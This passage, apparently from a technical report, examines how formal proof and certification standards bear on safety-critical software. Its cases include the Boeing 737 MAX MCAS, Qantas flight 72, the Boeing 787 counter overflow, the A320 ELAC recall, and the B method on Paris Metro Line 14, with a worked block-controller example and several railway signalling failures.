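| 787 generator counter | Not public | Probably not | Wrong implementation | Probably |
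| A320 recall | Not public | Unknown | Environment outside the assumptions | Probably not |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a tendency to pitch up because of where Boeing had placed its engines. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to lower the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 it responded to falsely high readings by repeatedly forcing the nose down, and both aircraft crashed. Regulators grounded the model in March 2019, and the US regulator took 20 months to approve its return, according to Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*

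In *Correctness by Construction*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2020) discusses the causes with Dewi Daniels. Daniels explains that MCAS would apply nose-down trim repeatedly until it reached the limit, because lowering the nose does not change the reading of a sensor that is stuck too high. As Daniels understood it, Boeing had checked in a simulator that a pilot could counteract one 2.5-degree movement, but had not simulated a failed sensor.

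According to the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, quoted by Ladkin, Boeing assumed in its 2016 hazard assessment that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within 4 seconds, and rated the event as hazardous. If a pilot took more than 10 seconds, the event would be catastrophic. Boeing then used a "statistical credit" to lower the rating to major, reasoning that a typical flight was unlikely to be outside normal conditions. The lower rating put MCAS at Level C. Boeing did not send the revised document to the FAA because it was not required to.

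The rating also affected the hardware. Ladkin explains that a hazardous event must not depend on a single component that fails more than once in ten million hours. He cites an average life of about 90,000 hours for such sensors on the Boeing 747, which implies a failure rate roughly 110 times that limit. If Boeing had kept the hazardous rating, it would have had to add a backup for the sensor.

The 737 Max crashes show that the process for choosing a level can go wrong, but they are not evidence about Level A software, because MCAS was not developed to that level. Developing it to Level A would probably not have corrected the requirement. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) concludes that "no amount of classical software testing" could have made the requirements adequate.

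Daniels and Tudor say that the MCAS code implemented its requirements correctly, and *Software is infrastructure* also says that MCAS performed as designed. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because, as *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) cautions, they have at best rudimentary insight into the specification. If the code did match the specification, a proof of that match would have succeeded and the aircraft would still have been dangerous. An attempt to prove that no single sensor failure could cause full nose-down trim would have failed, but someone at Boeing would first have had to ask for that proof.

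### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011).

Three units measured the angle of attack, and the flight control computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If one of these differed greatly from the other two units, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false reading, or "spike". But unit 1 was producing many spikes, and if one came 1.2 seconds after another, the computers could accept the second as valid and lower the nose.

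Airbus had developed the software to Level 1, the strictest level of DO-178A, and produced later revisions to Level A. According to the ATSB, its engineers wrote the functional requirements in a graphical language with formally defined symbols, and tools generated much of the code from them. This made the requirements precise and reduced the risk of coding errors, but a requirement could still overlook a case. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and flight tests had all missed the fault, which the ATSB traced to the design of the algorithm.

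Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it, according to ATSB (2011). Engineers trying to prove this property of the original design would have found the flaw if their model had let a faulty unit send any sequence of values, but the proof could have succeeded if they had modelled only the failures they knew about. The unit's manufacturer had not identified this type of failure in its safety analysis, and investigators knew of only three occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation.

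The ATSB classified the accident as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. It was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million hours. The limit for a hazardous failure is one per 10 million hours, so the design flaw was within the limit even though the accident injured more than 100 people.

### The Boeing 787 generator counter

On 1 May 2015, the FAA (2015) warned that any Boeing 787 left powered continuously for 248 days could lose all AC power, because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow and put all the units into fail-safe mode at the same time. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power* reports that Boeing found the problem itself and that the failure could happen in any phase of flight.

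The FAA did not describe the counter, but 248 days matches a common type, a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter overflows after 2³¹ steps, which take 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days. The door lock controller's fault was similar, because its one-byte counter also overflowed.

Airlines had to switch off the power at least every 120 days until they could install a correction. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software in all six control units on each affected aircraft. The FAA estimated that this main installation would take five hours and cost $425 for each of the 55 affected aircraft registered in the United States.

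The FAA did not state the software's assurance level, but Level A seems likely because the FAA warned that the fault could lead to loss of control. Boeing is unlikely to have required the generators to shut down after 248 days, which suggests an implementation error. But the requirements are not public, and the error may instead have been in a detailed requirement that specified too small a counter.

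Proof would most clearly have helped in this case. An engineer trying to prove that the counter could not overflow would have had to assume a limit on how long the aircraft stayed powered. Boeing could then have enlarged the counter or told airlines about the limit before delivery. A normal test would have revealed the fault only after eight months, unless the tester thought to start the counter near its maximum.

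Rushby wrote in 2011 that, according to incident reports and anecdotal evidence, essentially no flight software failures were due to programming errors. The 787 counter is probably an exception, although Boeing found it without a crash. It also shows that redundant control units protect against a broken part in one of them, but not against a fault in the software they all run.

### The Airbus A320 recall

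JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, pitched down without a command from the pilots on 30 October 2025. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes Airbus's alert to airlines, which called the loss of altitude "brief and limited" and said the autopilot had stayed on. Airbus found that one type of elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104.

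EASA ordered airlines on 28 November to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November. The FAA issued a matching emergency order the same day (FAA, 2026). The orders affected about 6,000 aircraft. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) describes the software fix as essentially a reversal of a recent update, which took a few hours at most. It adds that some older aircraft apparently needed new hardware. Airbus later said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

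The cause is still partly uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls a malfunction of the computer only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that in the worst case the elevators could move enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA's notice about the directive says more firmly that a software update introduced the vulnerability.

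None of these documents gives the assurance level, though the worst case suggests Level A. They also do not state what the update changed or whether the code met its specification. An ordinary code proof assumes that the computer runs the program as written and that stored values stay unchanged in memory. If radiation altered a value, that assumption was false and the proof would not have applied. Engineers could instead try to prove that the software detects or tolerates any single altered value, but they would have to include such alterations in the model. Airbus's remedy suggests that the earlier software tolerated altered values better, so the vulnerability was not purely a hardware problem.

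### Checking the requirements

Rushby thinks the weak point is the step from the requirements for a whole aircraft system to those for its software. He suggests using formal tools to check requirements against safety properties before anyone writes code. Daniels and Tudor add that such tools can show whether requirements are complete and consistent. These checks would help with cases like Qantas 72, where engineers had to consider many combinations of inputs. They would help less when the safety assessment starts from a false assumption, as Boeing's did about how quickly pilots would react.

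Rushby also suggests a *monitor*, a small separate program that checks a safety rule during flight and signals other systems to ignore the main program when it breaks the rule. A monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly. It replaces a dangerous action with a loss of function, which is often safer, but a false alarm could switch off a program that was working properly.

### What the low accident rate can show

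Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Rushby explains how this leads to the target of one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures to prevent, so each must occur less than once in 100 × 10 million hours, or one billion hours.

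IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, requires 4.6 billion hours without a failure to confirm such a rate with 99 percent confidence, according to a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce. The 28 million hours in the Qantas investigation are 0.6 percent of that. Adding up the hours of many aircraft types gives a larger total, but that total mixes different programs and is weak evidence about any one of them.

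Evidence about development can fill part of this gap. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, relates confidence that software has no faults to its chance of surviving many flights. If *p* is the probability that it is fault-free, and *q* is the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight, then:

*P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ*

Suppose a faulty program has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on each flight, and the fleet makes a million flights. The program would have only about a 0.005 percent chance of never failing. If engineers were instead 99 percent sure that the program was fault-free, that chance would be about 99 percent. Over a long period, safety depends almost entirely on the probability that the program is fault-free, which proof, testing and review can all raise.

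Rushby doubted that Level A made faults as rare as the official target implies. In his 2011 paper he estimated from known incidents that recent software failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He thought whole-aircraft testing might keep the failure rate of imperfect software below one in 1,000. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests about a one in 10,000 chance that a program is imperfect. On these rough estimates, the crash record could look excellent even if some certified programs contained dangerous faults.

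Daniels and Tudor argue that nearly 30 years of service show the DO-178B and DO-178C objectives to be sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record of some critical systems is "extraordinarily impressive". But they point out that arguing from service history is itself statistical, although Daniels and Tudor criticise statistical methods for software. To make the argument properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems reached the required rate and that following the standard was the reason. They could then estimate how likely the next aircraft is to reach it too.

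The standard's effect is hard to separate from other possible causes of the good record. Rushby mentions experienced manufacturers, thorough accident investigations and designs that change slowly. He worries that outsourcing software to companies without a safety culture could weaken these protections.

Redundancy, pilots and maintenance can also prevent a software fault from causing a crash. In his reply to Daniels, Ladkin named three flights that could have ended in the loss of an aircraft: a Malaysian Boeing 777 in 2005, Qantas 72, and another Qantas A330 later in 2008. He credited luck and piloting skill with saving them. Airlines prevented the 787 failure by switching the power off on schedule. On the 737 MAX, MCAS did not check its sensor against a second one, and Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct MCAS errors within seconds.

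## The B method and Paris Metro Line 14

Airbus introduced unit proof on its own initiative, but RATP, the Paris transport operator, required its supplier to prove the safety-critical software for Metro Line 14. The driverless line, also known as Météor, opened in October 1998. RATP's interest in proof began with an earlier train control system called SACEM.

### SACEM and the first proofs

Line A of the RER, the Paris region's express railway, opened at the end of 1977 and soon became overcrowded. RATP and the national railway, SNCF, wanted to run trains every 2 minutes instead of every 2 minutes 30 seconds, which would raise capacity by 25 percent and save them from building another line. The SACEM system allowed the shorter interval by continuously checking each train's speed against a safe limit and applying the emergency brake if the train exceeded it. *An International Survey of Industrial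 Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) records that SACEM was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

The manufacturers proposed using proof. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom, which led the consortium that built SACEM, knew that nobody could test the software exhaustively and looked for a mathematical alternative. RATP was somewhat sceptical at first. The engineers chose a method devised by the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare. Much as in Airbus's contracts, they wrote down what must be true before and after each procedure runs. They then proved by hand that if the first condition held, the second would hold after the code ran.

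In 1987 two outside experts, Jean-Raymond Abrial and Stéphane Natkin, audited the work. *The B method takes up floating-point numbers* (Lecomte and Dufour, 2012) reports that the auditors found the proofs worked well for the smallest procedures, but for procedures higher up, the formal statements became enormous and nobody could trace them back to the written requirements. The engineers could therefore prove that the code matched a statement without knowing whether it was what RATP had asked for. Abrial proposed rewriting the requirements in mathematical form and working down from them towards the code. A team did this by hand in 1988, the first application of what became the B method.

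Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, writes that trials on the railway revealed unsafe behaviour after the official validation had ended, and that formal proof then let engineers fix safety bugs the test campaigns had missed. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, a presentation by an RATP software manager, puts the total at about 20 design or coding errors and says that they delayed the opening by a year. SACEM entered service in August 1988 and reached the 2-minute interval in May 1989. According to Bonvoisin, nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation.

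SACEM's formal work took 120,000 hours (68 person-years) and covered about 9,000 lines of code, according to Craigen and colleagues. This was about 38 percent of the 315,000 hours spent on the whole project, and it came to 13 hours per line. The engineers completed about 0.6 lines per working day, compared with 2 to 6 for the developers of the Encrypted Packet Interface. SACEM's figure appears to include rewriting the specification as well as the proofs, and its engineers had almost no tools. The formal work did not reduce the effort spent on testing.

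The people Craigen and colleagues interviewed believed that formal methods had not increased the overall cost, but they had no figures to support this. However, Dolle, an engineer at Siemens, which had taken over Matra's railway business, wrote in *Le CBTC* (2007) that the formal validation was very expensive for RATP.

GEC Alsthom then used B from the start of development on smaller systems. One of these, a speed control system for SNCF, had about 19,000 lines of code, and the engineers left out part of the proof to meet their deadlines.

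### A worked example: one train in a block

A block is a stretch of track that only one train may occupy at a time. Suppose a controller has to decide whether a train may enter a block. In B, the engineer begins with an *abstract machine*, a mathematical description of the data and the operations that can change them. The machine for this block has one variable, *trains*, the set of trains the controller has let into the block. The set starts empty.

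The machine also has an *invariant*, a rule that must hold at all times. If card(*trains*) is the number of trains in the set, the invariant is:

*card(trains) ≤ 1*

The operation *request(t)* deals with a train *t* that asks to enter:

- If *trains* is empty, add *t* to it and answer "yes".
- Otherwise, leave *trains* alone and answer "no".

A real machine would need another operation for a train leaving the block.

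**The proof obligation.** The B tools generate the obligation for each operation: if the invariant holds before it, the invariant must also hold afterwards. When the answer is "no", nothing changes, so the invariant still holds. When the answer is "yes", the obligation is:

*If card(trains) ≤ 1 and trains = ∅, then card(trains ∪ {t}) ≤ 1*

The symbol ∅ means the empty set, and ∪ combines two sets. Adding one train to an empty set gives a set of one, so the statement is true. If the engineer had forgotten to check that the block was empty, the condition *trains* = ∅ would be missing, and the statement would be false whenever another train was already in the block. The proof would then fail.

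**The refinement.** Ordinary programming languages have no convenient way to store a mathematical set, and this controller only needs to know whether the set is empty. The engineer therefore replaces *trains* with a variable called *occupied*, which is either true or false, and states how the two are related:

*occupied = true exactly when trains ≠ ∅*

The new version of *request(t)* checks *occupied*. If it is false, the operation sets it to true and returns "yes"; otherwise it returns "no". A second proof obligation requires the new version to return the same result as the old one and to preserve the relation between the variables. If *occupied* is false, *trains* is empty, so both versions return "yes", and afterwards *occupied* is true and *trains* contains *t*. If *occupied* is true, both versions return "no" and change nothing.

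If the programmer forgot to set *occupied* to true, it would still be false after the first train entered, and the controller would let in a second train. The second proof obligation would fail, because *trains* would contain a train while *occupied* was false. The obligation also rules out a controller that refuses every train, which would satisfy the invariant but give the wrong answer when the block was empty.

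**The code.** The refined version is now so close to a program that a tool can translate it directly, for example into the programming language Ada:

```
procedure Request (T : in Train; Ok : out Boolean) is
begin
   if not Occupied then
      Occupied := True;
      Ok := True;
   else
      Ok := False;
   end if;
end Request;
```

Larger developments go through several refinements. Each one preserves the properties already proved, as *Foundations of the B Method* explains, so the final code satisfies the invariant of the first machine. Refinement closes the gap that class A1 left between design and code.

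Real invariants are not much more complicated. In Lecomte and Dufour's examples, a train's doors may be unlocked only if its speed is zero, and the free track ahead must be long enough for an emergency stop.

Small mistakes are still easy to make, as an example in Dolle's article shows. The specification requires a train to brake if the positions it covers overlap a forbidden zone. The refined program compares the end points and leaves the brake off if the front of the train is at or before the start of the zone. But a train covering positions 1 to 5 and a zone covering 5 to 9 share position 5, so the specification requires braking. The test should have been "before". Dolle leaves the proof of this case, which fails, as an exercise for the reader, so the mistake may be deliberate.

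### What engineers have to trust

A B proof connects the abstract machine with the last refinement. Dolle describes how Siemens checks the steps before and after it:

| Step | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements to abstract machine | Engineers misunderstand or omit a requirement | Review, and tests based on the written requirements |
| Last refinement to Ada | The translator makes an error | Two independent translators |
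| Ada to running program | The compiler or processor makes an error | Coded processor |

Engineers also have to trust the proof tool, Atelier B, since a flaw in it could cause it to accept a false statement as proved. Pelhate's diagram of the development process includes a step for validating the proof work but does not explain that step.

B cannot express real-time limits directly, so engineers also assume that the program runs at regular intervals and rely on the hardware to ensure that it does. According to Abrial in *Formal Methods*, the safety software in each Line 14 computer runs as a single uninterruptible task every 350 milliseconds.

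The program also depends on data describing the track. Line 14's developers kept these data separate so that they could use the same program on different sections of the line. They proved the program correct assuming that the data followed certain rules, such as linking the track sections in the correct order. If the data put the end of a block 50 metres from its true position, the program would apply its protection against two trains sharing a block to the wrong stretch of track, and every proof would still be valid.

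RATP therefore checked the data separately. It built a tool that reconstructed a description of the line from the data in the computers and compared it with the original description. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that this check alone identified "a great many errors", but does not give a number.

### The coded processor

The SACEM consortium developed the coded processor in the 1980s to detect errors made while a program is running. The computer stores each variable *X* as two numbers: its ordinary value, *XF*, and a control number, *XC*. Dolle gives the formula:

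*XC = −(2ᵏ × XF mod A) + BX + D*

Here "mod *A*" means the remainder after dividing by *A*. The constants *A* and 2ᵏ determine how strong the protection is. *BX* is a signature that depends on the variable and the calculations that produced it. *D* changes on every cycle so the computer can detect out-of-date values.

For example, suppose *A* is 97, 2ᵏ is 16, and *D* is left out. If *X* is 3 with signature 20 and *Y* is 4 with signature 30, their control numbers are −48 + 20 = −28 and −64 + 30 = −34. To add *X* and *Y*, the computer adds the values to get 7 and separately adds the control numbers to get −62.

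To check the result, it multiplies 7 by 16, which gives 112, or 15 mod 97. Adding this to −62 gives −47, which is 50 mod 97, the sum of the two signatures (20 + 30). A tool can predict this sum from the source code before the program runs, without knowing the values of *X* and *Y*.

Two kinds of error would change the result:

- If a hardware fault turned the 7 into an 8, the check would give 66.
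- If the compiler used the wrong variable, *W*, which also happened to be 4 but had signature 41, the check would give 61. An ordinary test would miss this error because the sum would still be 7.

With such a small *A*, about one random error in 97 would pass the check. In Siemens' systems *A* is around 10¹⁴, so about one in 100 trillion would. A separate device, built so that its failures are safe, compares the signatures at the end of each cycle. If they differ, it sets all outputs to their most restrictive state. According to Dolle, this keeps the whole system's rate of dangerous failures below one per billion hours.

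This protection assumes that the compiler and the tool that predicts the signatures do not make matching errors. Siemens justifies this assumption on the grounds that different people built the two tools. The coded processor also does not detect design errors. If the block controller's program let two trains into the block, it would run exactly as written and produce the correct signatures. B is meant to prevent that kind of error.

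Both suit railways particularly well. A train that stops is usually safe, so the system can respond to any doubtful result by braking, whereas flight control software must keep working. Lecomte and Dufour add that the safety-critical part of a train control system is often a fairly simple monitor, like the one Rushby proposed for aircraft. A complex program chooses the speed, and the monitor applies the emergency brake if the train goes too fast. The monitor can also work using only whole numbers and true-or-false values. In 2012 B did not yet support the floating-point numbers that most avionics software uses.

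### How Line 14 was developed

After SACEM, RATP wanted proof to guide development instead of following it. In 1993 it paid to turn the B tools into an industrial product, Atelier B, and in 1995 it required Matra Transport International to use B for Line 14's safety software. The system had to control driverless trains and protect trains with drivers, who could ignore a signal.

Pelhate and Abrial give the following figures for the part developed in B:

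| Measure | Line 14 |
|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% |
| Proved with human help | 8.1%, or about 2,250 |
| Estimated time for those proofs | 7.1 person-months |

The last figure is not directly comparable with SACEM's much larger 68 person-years, because the two measure different things. Abrial calculated it by assuming that one person could complete 15 proofs a day and work 21 days a month, not from timesheets. It covers only the proofs that needed human help, not the work of writing 115,000 lines of B and correcting them when a proof failed. On LOCK, writing the formal specifications took much longer than proving them. Still, the figure shows that by the late 1990s proof no longer had to be the largest part of the work, provided that engineers wrote the program with proof in mind.

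No total for Line 14's labour is available. Pelhate says that software developed in B costs about the same as software developed and validated conventionally. Lecomte and Dufour also call the economic balance neutral. They say nobody has proved that B reduces costs, but they consider it clear that it reduces risk. Pelhate worked for the operator that had promoted B, and Lecomte for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B, so neither was impartial. But Pelhate also reports that Matra went on to use B for all its projects, even for parts that were not safety-critical, which it would be unlikely to do if the method were much more expensive. By the time Matra developed an airport shuttle at Roissy nine years later, only 3.3 percent of the proof obligations needed human help.

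Some of the savings came from testing, because Matra did no unit tests on the B software. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994) explain in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* that the proof obligations cover every path through a procedure and every possible value of its variables, which tests cannot do. Functional tests of the complete software were still necessary, because only they could show whether it did what the customer wanted.

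Abrial estimates that the B software was only about a third of the whole program. Boulanger and Gallardo count 150,000 lines of Ada for the generated code and its data together. If they counted lines the same way as Pelhate, about 64,000 of those lines were data, which the proof did not verify.

### The "no bugs" claim

People often cite Line 14 as a case of proved software without bugs. The claim has several versions:

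- Dolle wrote in 2007 that nobody had found an anomaly in any software developed with B and the coded processor since Line 14 opened.
- ClearSy's *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that the Line 14 software was still at version 1.0 in 2007, with no bug detected.
- Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had "never needed any modification" once it was in service.

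The claims therefore come from the manufacturer, the company that sells the proof tool, and the customer that insisted on B. They cover only faults that people noticed after the line opened, in the one-third of the program that Matra developed in B. Bonvoisin's version also differs slightly from the others, since an operator may leave software unmodified despite a minor fault.

The claims do not mean that the software was free of faults when Matra finished its proofs. RATP validated the software itself in parallel, using different methods. It built 23 models of the safety functions and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final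 release.

Boulanger and Gallardo do not say what the 110 anomalies were. Some may have been errors in the requirements, which the B model would have reproduced, and others may have been in code not written in B. The total may also include the same fault more than once if it appeared in several versions. But the number is hard to reconcile with Abrial's statement that the tests of the complete software were "all successful", unless he meant Matra's own tests or the final version. Claude Hennebert, a senior RATP official, was more cautious in 1998, saying that the software had been almost perfect at the first attempt.

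The line's service record is still impressive. By 2007 it carried 350,000 passengers a day, so its software was used far more than SCOMP or the other A1 systems. RATP also had less reason than a vendor to hide faults, although it had staked its reputation on B. The line grew from seven stations in 2001 to eight by 2007, and because the program and data were separate, RATP may have been able to change only the data.

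Line 14's success cannot be attributed to proof alone. The system also had the coded processor, a second validation by the customer and thousands of functional tests, and nobody built an unproved version for comparison. It also had to withstand only accidents and malfunctions, whereas a certified smart-card chip has to resist deliberate attacks.

### Who required the proof

RATP made use of the B method a condition of its contract with Matra. None of the accounts of the project mentions a law requiring it. The railway standard EN 50128 could not have required it either. Bonvoisin dates the standard's first edition to 2001, three years after Line 14 opened, and the standard only recommended formal methods.

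SACEM came closer to an official mandate. The manufacturers began the proofs by choice, but Dehbonei and Mejia write that the certification authorities then asked for an additional check on the statements used in them, which led to the B specification. RATP had convened a special ten-member committee to approve SACEM because France had never certified anything like it. The request for the additional check applied only to SACEM.

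RATP was an unusually capable customer. It paid for the tool, trained its own staff to read formal specifications and checked the supplier's work independently. It also had only one supplier to deal with. When it began to renew other metro lines in the early 2000s, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used B, and European rules on competition in public procurement prevented RATP from requiring it. RATP instead asked bidders to use B or another method that they could show had "an equivalent proving capacity". A procurement officer had similarly stopped the US Air Force from specifying class B2.

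Some suppliers responded with methods that did not include proof, as the standard allowed. RATP then gave suppliers proof tools that worked on software developed by other means, and in 2010 it began doing such proofs itself.

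## The service record of railway systems rated SIL4

### B products after Line 14

After Line 14, suppliers used the B method in products they could sell to many metros. Matra used B again for the shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport in Roissy. Siemens later adapted the Line 14 system for other cities and, more recently, for Line 4 in Paris (Leuschel, *Programming in B*, 2024). Alstom's Urbalis 400 runs on more than 100 metro lines totalling 1,250 km, about a quarter of the market for communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their positions by radio. These figures come from *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020), a retrospective by staff of ClearSy, the company behind Atelier B.

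According to the same retrospective, a typical program that supervises a train's speed and triggers its emergency brake has about 101,000 lines of B, plus 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that are not safety-critical. Atelier B generates 23,000 proof obligations and proves 83 percent of them automatically, leaving about 3,900 for people to prove.

To help the prover, engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules. A false rule could make the prover accept a false statement, so each rule needs a proof. Software proved 85 percent of the rules. Engineers had to prove the other 450 or so in ordinary language for a third party to check, so the proof of the program depends partly on arguments that no machine has checked.

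Some projects are much larger. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a real controller with about 500,000 lines of B, 300,000 lines of generated Ada and 160,000 proof obligations, and calls proof a substantial part of the development cost. If 17 percent of those obligations needed human help, and one person could complete 15 a day, as Abrial assumed for Line 14, the manual work would take seven or eight person-years.

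ClearSy also uses B for small programs that control platform doors. The controller it installed in Stockholm in 2017 has a SIL4 certificate. A similar one on São Paulo's Line 15 has a SIL3 certificate covering the risk that the doors open at the wrong time. Lecomte and colleagues stress that software cannot be SIL4 by itself, even when developed with B, because the hardware can fail. ClearSy's newer safety platform therefore runs two separately compiled versions of each program on each of two processors. If any of the four results differs, the faulty processor restarts.

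### Proofs about whole systems and track data

ClearSy has also applied proof to the safety of a whole train control system, in two projects dated 2012 and 2014 on New York's Flushing line (line 7). Its engineers wrote down why the new system should be safe, including assumptions about equipment and staff procedures. They then used Event-B, an extension of B for describing whole systems, to prove that safety followed from those reasons and assumptions.

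A simplified argument might rest on three assumptions:

- The reported position of the rear of the train in front is wrong by at most 5 metres.
- The controller tells the following train to stop at least 20 metres short of that reported position.
- The following train overshoots its stopping point by at most 10 metres.

The gap is then at least 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 metres. If wheel slip could make the position wrong by 12 metres, the result would be 20 − 12 − 10 = −2 metres and the proof would fail. The engineers would also find that they needed a fourth assumption, that the train in front never rolls backwards.

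ClearSy had earlier tried to avoid very large models of complete signalling systems. In New York it used a collection of one- or two-page models that people without specialist training could read. Reusing them halved the effort on the second project. ClearSy has since applied the approach to new automatic metro lines in Paris.

Suppliers also use B's mathematical language to check track data, which the software proofs assume to be correct. Engineers once spent more than six months checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand. With the rules written in B, a computer can do this check in minutes, although people still have to write and review the rules. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) applies this approach to the European Train Control System (ETCS), using an industrial simulator's database. It checks whether the data follow the rules but does not prove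 that the train control system is safe.

### Evidence of faults in service

The number of lines equipped shows that operators keep buying B products, but not how many faults those products have had. Lecomte and colleagues make a specific claim only about Line 14, where they say nobody detected a bug after the proof was complete, whether in validation, on-site testing or service. The 110 anomalies that RATP found cast doubt on this claim, as they do on Abrial's account of the tests. For the Alstom lines and the door controllers, the retrospective gives no counts of faults, near misses or software corrections.

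There is very little independent data on how SIL4 railway systems perform in service. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021), a survey of the research literature, found that 79 of the studies it covered, or 24 percent, were industrial. Most of these were experience reports, which people usually write about their own projects. No regulator appears to publish separate failure rates for formally proved software.

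The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that Britain's national standard for recording signalling failures had a blank template for ETCS. The industry had issued the standard in 2008, before it had much experience with ETCS, and copied the blank template into the 2016 replacement. Without agreed categories of failure, nobody could have compared suppliers or methods reliably.

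Serious train accidents attract public investigations, and no known investigation has attributed an accident to software developed in B. This is useful evidence about the worst failures, but it provides little information about faults that caused a delay or that a driver corrected in time.

### Three failures in other train control systems

| Incident | System | Main error | What is known about its development | Harm |
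|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian line, Wales, October 2017 | Ansaldo STS train control, meant to achieve SIL4 | Missing requirement for an independent check | EN 50128 process of reviews and tests | None |
| Joo Koon, Singapore, November 2017 | Thales CBTC, level not stated | Unforeseen sequence of failures | Method not public | 37 people injured |
| Tsuen Wan line, Hong Kong, March 2019 | Alstom-Thales CBTC, level not stated | Coding error in a poorly documented design | Contract required EN 50128 and EN 50129, but experts found that the work did not comply | Two drivers taken to hospital |

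#### The Cambrian line

On the Cambrian line, a computer called the radio block centre sends trains limits on how far and how fast they may go. Ansaldo STS designed it to SIL4, but signallers entered temporary speed limits through a separate system, GEST, which was SIL2.

The radio block centre stored the temporary limits in memory that was erased when it restarted on the evening of 19 October 2017. GEST should have sent it a copy, but part of the GEST program had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and the limits never arrived.

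Ansaldo STS knew that SIL2 was not enough for this task, so it relied on signallers to check the limits on a screen before trains could run. But the part of the program that had failed also updated the screen, so it still showed the old limits as active. Four trains ran without the limits the next morning. One passed at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h zone meant to give people enough warning at a level crossing.

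RAIB says EN 50128 uses "formal methods of verification and validation", but the process RAIB describes consists of written requirements, reviews and tests, and RAIB mentions no mathematical proof of GEST. The requirements did not state that the signallers' screen needed a separate data path. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and others in Spain wrote the program, so the programmers probably did not know the separate path was needed.

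A code proof would have caught the problem only if its specification covered a failure of part of the program. A system-level proof would have had a better chance, because the engineers would have had to state that the screen was independent of the upload. The independent assessor nearly exposed the gap when it asked for a full safety assessment of GEST, but it instead accepted the French railway's review of a related system that was still changing.

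#### Joo Koon

On 15 November 2017, one train hit another at Joo Koon station in Singapore, on a line that was running both an old signalling system and a new Thales system. The new system normally keeps a protective "bubble" around each train. According to a graphic in The Straits Times (2017), the train in front lost its bubble when it passed a trackside device at Clementi station.

Singapore's transport minister blamed a "software logic issue". In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018), Khaw explained that the software could not handle a particular combination of failures that arose from running the two systems together. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) states that the conditions also had to occur in a specific order. Thales had not anticipated this, and neither the drivers nor the control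 centre knew that a train could lose its bubble.

Khaw did not say how Thales had developed the software or whether it met its specification. The error resembles the one behind Qantas flight 72, where the designers also overlooked a pattern of failures. Proving that the code met its specification would probably not have helped unless the specification required trains to keep their protection under any sequence of failures.

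#### Hong Kong

The Hong Kong collision happened at night during a drill, before the new system had entered passenger service. The Tsuen Wan line had three control computers. The second was an up-to-date copy of the first, but the third received only some of the data and had to rebuild the rest when it took over. MTR, the rail operator, had asked for this unusual arrangement so that trains could keep running if the first two computers failed.

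*Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, traces the collision to a programming error made in July 2017. The third computer did not run the routine that should have rebuilt its data about a crossover between two tracks. Without the data needed to prevent a collision there, it allowed two trains to enter the crossover at the same time.

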